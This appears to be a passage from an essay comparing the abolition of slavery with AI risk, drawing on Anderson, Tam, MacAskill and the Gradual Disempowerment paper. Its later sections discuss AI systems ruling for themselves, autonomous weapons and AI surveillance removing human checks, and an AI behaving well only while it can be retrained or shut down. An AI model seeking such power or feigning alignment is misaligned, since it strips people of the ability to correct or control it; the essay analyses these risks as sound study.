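Anderson concludes that the correction has to come from the powerless, through what she calls contention: complaints, strikes, flight and anything else that presses a claim and disrupts business as usual. Contention gives rulers a reason to listen as well as information. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson answers that enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south asking to be enslaved. She compares contention to the blind trials that guard medical researchers against wishful thinking, which make an answer more reliable but don't guarantee that it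 is true.

Anderson's best-known example of bias is the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women at once but thought that freeing enslaved people should take decades. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, he defended the delay by imagining that people freed immediately would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former owners could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson puts this down to his privilege and his isolation from enslaved people.

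Condorcet is good evidence of bias but weaker evidence that only contention can correct it. He accepted women's equality without a mass movement of women forcing him to. He lived among women and knew what they could do, so knowing people may sometimes be enough to correct a bias against them.

The Caribbean planters are also better evidence for Anderson's account of bias than for her remedy. Jamaican magistrates praised the "moderation" of an overseer whose workers had complained of his punishments. The people who learned from contention were mostly not the ones it was directed against. Revolts changed some minds in Britain, and in Saint-Domingue they left French officials little choice, but they did not improve the planters' moral reasoning. After the risings of 1823 and 1831, whites in Barbados and Jamaica tore down chapels.

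Tam also objects that most Britons already thought slavery was wrong before the campaign of 1787, so there was no moral error to correct. In Tam's view, they did nothing because each went along with what the others expected and because Britain took pride in its commerce. The campaigners succeeded by persuading people that national honour required ending the slave trade. Tam's other objection is that enslaved people had little direct part in this campaign. They had revolted throughout history, so their revolts can't explain a breakthrough between 1787 and 1807.

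The debates of 1807 support Tam, since by then opponents of the ban had largely stopped defending the trade as just. But a bias can survive in the terms of a reform even after everyone agrees that the practice is wrong. In 1833 Parliament compensated the owners and gave the freed people nothing. Anderson adds that whites called freed people lazy when they refused to work long hours for their old masters, although many were growing food for their families. These judgements look much like Condorcet's.

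Buchanan argues in *The Perpetual Struggle* (2022) that rulers and rebels both have to justify themselves morally, because they need followers to cooperate and people cooperate best when they share moral rules. He thinks the contest between them produced ideas such as natural rights and the rule of law. If he is right, rulers who didn't need followers would have much less reason to care whether anyone thought their rule was just.

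### How injustice helped to end slavery

Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, argues more hopefully that slavery's injustice was part of the reason it ended. Blake (2012), reviewing a later collection of Cohen's essays, sets out the argument's premises. Slavery was unjust because it conflicted with enslaved people's material well-being, autonomy and dignity. The same facts led enslaved people to resist, at a cost to their owners, and led others to object on moral grounds. Both kinds of opposition weakened slavery.

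Philosophers disagree about whether citing the injustice of slavery adds anything to an explanation. A sceptic can fairly say that enslaved people fought back because they hated being whipped and overworked, and that calling their treatment unjust explains nothing more about their resistance. But the injustice does help to explain why strangers took their side, since crowds don't petition Parliament to free convicted robbers, who also hate prison.

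Blake raises two other doubts. The first is that people are good at explaining injustice away, so an institution's injustice is a poor guide to how long it will last. His example is economic inequality in the United States, which many poorer voters support. The second is that an institution can return under another name, as much of American slavery did in the segregation laws known as Jim Crow. Apprenticeship in the British colonies and the work passbooks that France later imposed in its colonies are milder examples.

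The timing of abolition is also a problem for Cohen. Slavery was as unjust in 1600 as in 1800, and enslaved people resisted it in both centuries. Injustice seems to bring an institution down only when its victims can make it hard to maintain, or when someone else is willing and able to act for them.

### Animals and children

Animals and small children can't organise a revolt, yet many countries have laws against mistreating them. This suggests that the powerful sometimes protect victims who haven't resisted. Britain's Parliament banned cruelty to cattle in 1822. In August 1833, the month it abolished slavery, it also barred most textile mills from employing children under nine.

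Anderson's defenders could answer that such protection is shallow. Under the law of 1822, cattle were still property, and their owners could still slaughter them. The law resembles the amelioration policy of the 1820s, which capped floggings without freeing anyone. On this view, sympathy can make domination milder, but only a lever can end it. This seems largely true of farm animals but less true of children, whom most countries now send to school and treat as full citizens once they grow up.

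Children, however, have unusual advantages. Most have parents who love them, and every legislator was once a child. In the 1830s adult mill workers also campaigned to limit children's hours, partly in the hope of shortening their own. People enslaved in Jamaica had few relatives among British voters. These advantages explain why children did well without a lever, but they don't explain the case of animals.

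A better reply is that other people supplied the lever, since those who care about animals can vote, sue and boycott. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the oppressed must always resist for themselves, but not the weaker claim that somebody must be able to impose consequences on those responsible for mistreatment.

Animal Charity Evaluators compares today's campaigners for animals with the British abolitionists. Both had to persuade people with little personal connection to the victims. In both cases, many people profited from the practice, but few thought ending it would ruin society. The American South differed because slavery was much more important there. The comparison is limited because enslaved people could testify and revolt, and did. But it suggests that acting for people with no lever is easiest when it requires little sacrifice from the rest of society.

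### MacAskill and what he leaves out

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, uses abolition to argue that moral change is contingent, meaning that it depends on choices people might not have made. He asks why a successful antislavery campaign arose in Britain and in no earlier slave society. He credits this partly to a small group of Quakers, above all Benjamin Lay, who saw slavery in Barbados and later staged shocking protests to shame Quakers who owned slaves.

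Wyman-McCarthy notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown but stresses what activists chose to do, whereas Brown stresses the unusual moment after Britain lost its American colonies. MacAskill thinks the present is another such moment, when values can still change but may soon become fixed.

80,000 Hours gives an argument, drawing on Brown's work, that abolition was contingent. If it had been inevitable, several independent movements should have appeared over the centuries, but only one lasted. This is suggestive, but industrialisation also began only once, and in the same country, so this single case can't show whether the Quakers or industrialisation mattered more. Britain also went on to spread abolition with its navy and empire, which left little room for a second, independent movement.

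In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) complains that MacAskill makes abolition a story about people changing their minds. MacAskill singles out Lay but does not mention Toussaint Louverture, Dessalines or Lincoln. Haiti appears mostly in the endnotes, and Schliesser doesn't recall any mention of the American Civil War. In his reading, MacAskill treats revolts as important mainly because they encouraged or delayed moral change. MacAskill writes little about war or paying off slave owners, and he treats political violence as simply bad. Schliesser thinks this is because MacAskill isn't interested in institutions or in the force sometimes needed to end them.

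MacAskill acknowledges that a full account would need its own book and cover countless acts of resistance by enslaved people. He sets these acts aside because they are easy to explain, whereas it is surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. This is reasonable for explaining why the British campaign began, but it is a poor basis for the advice he gives on how to end an injustice, under the slogan "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour". The British planters gave way to a settlement that included £20 million in compensation, but the French lost Saint-Domingue to an army.

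Enslaved people always resisted, so MacAskill can treat resistance as background, but it may still have been necessary for abolition. Nobody mentions oxygen when explaining why a house burned down, though the fire needed it. Some researchers now worry that AI will remove a similar background condition, one that has always helped to keep rulers in check.

### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that they can't function without human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has depended on human work.

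In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need was a major reason for public schools and wider political rights. They point to states funded by oil revenue, which tax their citizens less and answer to them less. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse an order or let a rebellion succeed.

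AI could gradually replace all of these people without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. Companies and governments would hand work to AI to keep up with their rivals. Remedies could also backfire. If a state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could pay their bills, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In an economic scenario in the paper, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might feel secure until shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

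France's behaviour in the Caribbean supports part of this argument. It upheld freedom there while it needed black soldiers to fight Britain, and Bonaparte restored slavery once peace made them less necessary.

The plantations are harder to reconcile with the idea that being needed protects people. Few rulers have depended on their subjects' labour as completely as Caribbean planters did, yet the planters ruled by terror. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that existing institutions are just, but the plantations suggest that being needed gives people little protection by itself. It helped enslaved people mainly when they could withhold their labour or military service and survive the punishment.

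### Which levers would survive

Labour was the most readily available lever, but withholding it works only while the employer can't find a substitute. In 1838 John Gladstone, who owned the Demerara estate where the rebels of 1823 had met, brought indentured workers from India to British Guiana because he expected to lose control of his apprentices. Capable AI would be a much cheaper substitute. Strikes would stay effective longest in jobs that machines still did badly, which might include repairs and building work. But a strike would also give employers another reason to automate, which could reduce workers' bargaining power.

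The rebels in Jamaica destroyed a great deal of property in a couple of weeks. AI also depends on property, including data centres, chip factories and power stations, which are expensive and slow to rebuild. But whoever runs an AI model can keep copies of it in several places, whereas a planter whose mill burned down might lose the harvest. Attacks on power stations could also cut off the electricity that people need for their homes and hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help states stop unrest before it has any effect. Even under slavery, destruction achieved little by itself, as the revolts of 1760 in Jamaica and 1816 in Barbados showed.

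Britain and France lost tens of thousands of soldiers, mostly to disease, trying to hold colonies by force. Soldiers could also change sides, as Dessalines and his fellow officers did in 1802. Autonomous weapons would not get sick, and they would have no relatives among the people they controlled. If a few humans ruled through AI, the main remaining check of this kind would be the AI's willingness to refuse an order. If AI systems ruled for themselves, there might be no such check.

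In 1793 France had to keep raising its offers to the insurgents of Saint-Domingue because Spain was recruiting them too. Rival AI rulers might compete as fiercely, but they would probably want chips and electricity more than human recruits. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push states into relying on AI sooner. If so, the kind of rivalry that helped free people in Saint-Domingue would leave people today with less power. A rival could still offer refuge, as Britain's laws did more or less by accident for people escaping from French colonies.

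Testimony to an outside public is the most promising of the historical levers because it doesn't require anyone to need the victims. The readers of the *Anti-Slavery Reporter* wanted nothing from Kitty Hylton, but they could act because they lived beyond the planters' control and had influence over Parliament. If AI rulers controlled one country, voters and governments elsewhere could act on testimony in the same way. If AI rulers controlled the whole world, there would be no outside public, unless other AI systems had power of their own and cared what happened to people.

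Testimony would also have to reach its audience. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get more of their news and culture through AI, which could bury a true report or surround it with convincing fakes. Mary Prince's editors felt they had to print letters vouching for her. People would find it harder to believe a witness whose words and scars an AI could easily have invented.

### Whether an AI could be made to care

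The British campaign is the best reason to think that powerless people don't always need a lever of their own. Enslaved people couldn't punish a weaver in Manchester, yet huge numbers of people who gained little from slavery signed petitions against it. Concern also outlasted the danger of revolt, since Britain kept patrolling against the slave trade after 1838 and Louis-Napoléon did not restore slavery.

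These examples are encouraging, but British campaigners could still put pressure on Parliament. If nobody could put pressure on AI rulers, the rulers themselves would have to care about people to treat them well. Developers can try to shape an AI's values before it has much power, which is an advantage enslaved people never had, since nobody could choose a planter's character before he inherited an estate.

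Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, attempts this by training Claude with a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some of the most dangerous cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic prioritizes safety because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If this works, Claude's refusals would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders.

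It is hard to know whether an AI would treat people well once they had no power over it. An AI that behaves well while people can retrain it or shut it down may do so because it shares their values or because it has no better option. Historians face a similar difficulty with rulers. Bonaparte praised the liberty of black people while he needed black soldiers, and restored slavery once he needed them less. The clearest test would be to give the AI power that nobody could take back, but then a bad result would come too late to correct.

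Anderson's argument also applies to the people who write the values. They hold considerable power over everyone who will live with the result, and they may not notice their own biases. If someone in 1780 had built an AI on the views of enlightened men like Condorcet, it might have supported decades more slavery as humane. If values soon become fixed, as MacAskill fears, people might have few chances to correct such a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even AI systems that do what their designers intend could together leave people with no influence.

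Much may depend on how much the powerful must give up to treat others well. Most Britons could oppose slavery without giving up much. If AI makes economies vastly richer, keeping everyone comfortable might take a tiny share of output, and even mild concern for people could be enough. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because people need land, energy and raw materials that AI systems could also use, and rulers who set these aside for people might lose ground to rivals who didn't.

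### Where the comparison with slavery fails

Planters' need for labour gave enslaved people most of their levers, but it was also why traders had captured them. AI rulers with no use for human labour would have no economic reason to enslave anyone, and would be more likely to neglect people or push them aside. Indigenous peoples, whose land settlers often wanted more than their labour, may be a closer comparison. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous artists in North America are producing remarkable work with the help of modern technology, while their cultures have little influence on the states around them. They think human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

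Planters and enslaved people also shared a human nature. Planters knew what it was to feel pain or lose a child, and British readers could imagine both. This helped enslaved people less than one might hope, since the petitioners of 1824 sympathised with John Smith and mostly ignored Quamina. An AI might not feel even that much kinship with people, but it also might not have the planters' greed or pride. Anderson's evidence about how power distorts moral judgement comes entirely from humans, and nobody yet knows how far it applies to a machine that learned from their writing.

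The two situations also differ in who holds power at the start. Enslaved people had to win it from their rulers, while people today still own and run the AI systems they worry about. For now, they need to avoid giving that power away. Guadeloupe's black soldiers, for example, controlled their island until their commander welcomed the French general who began to disarm them.
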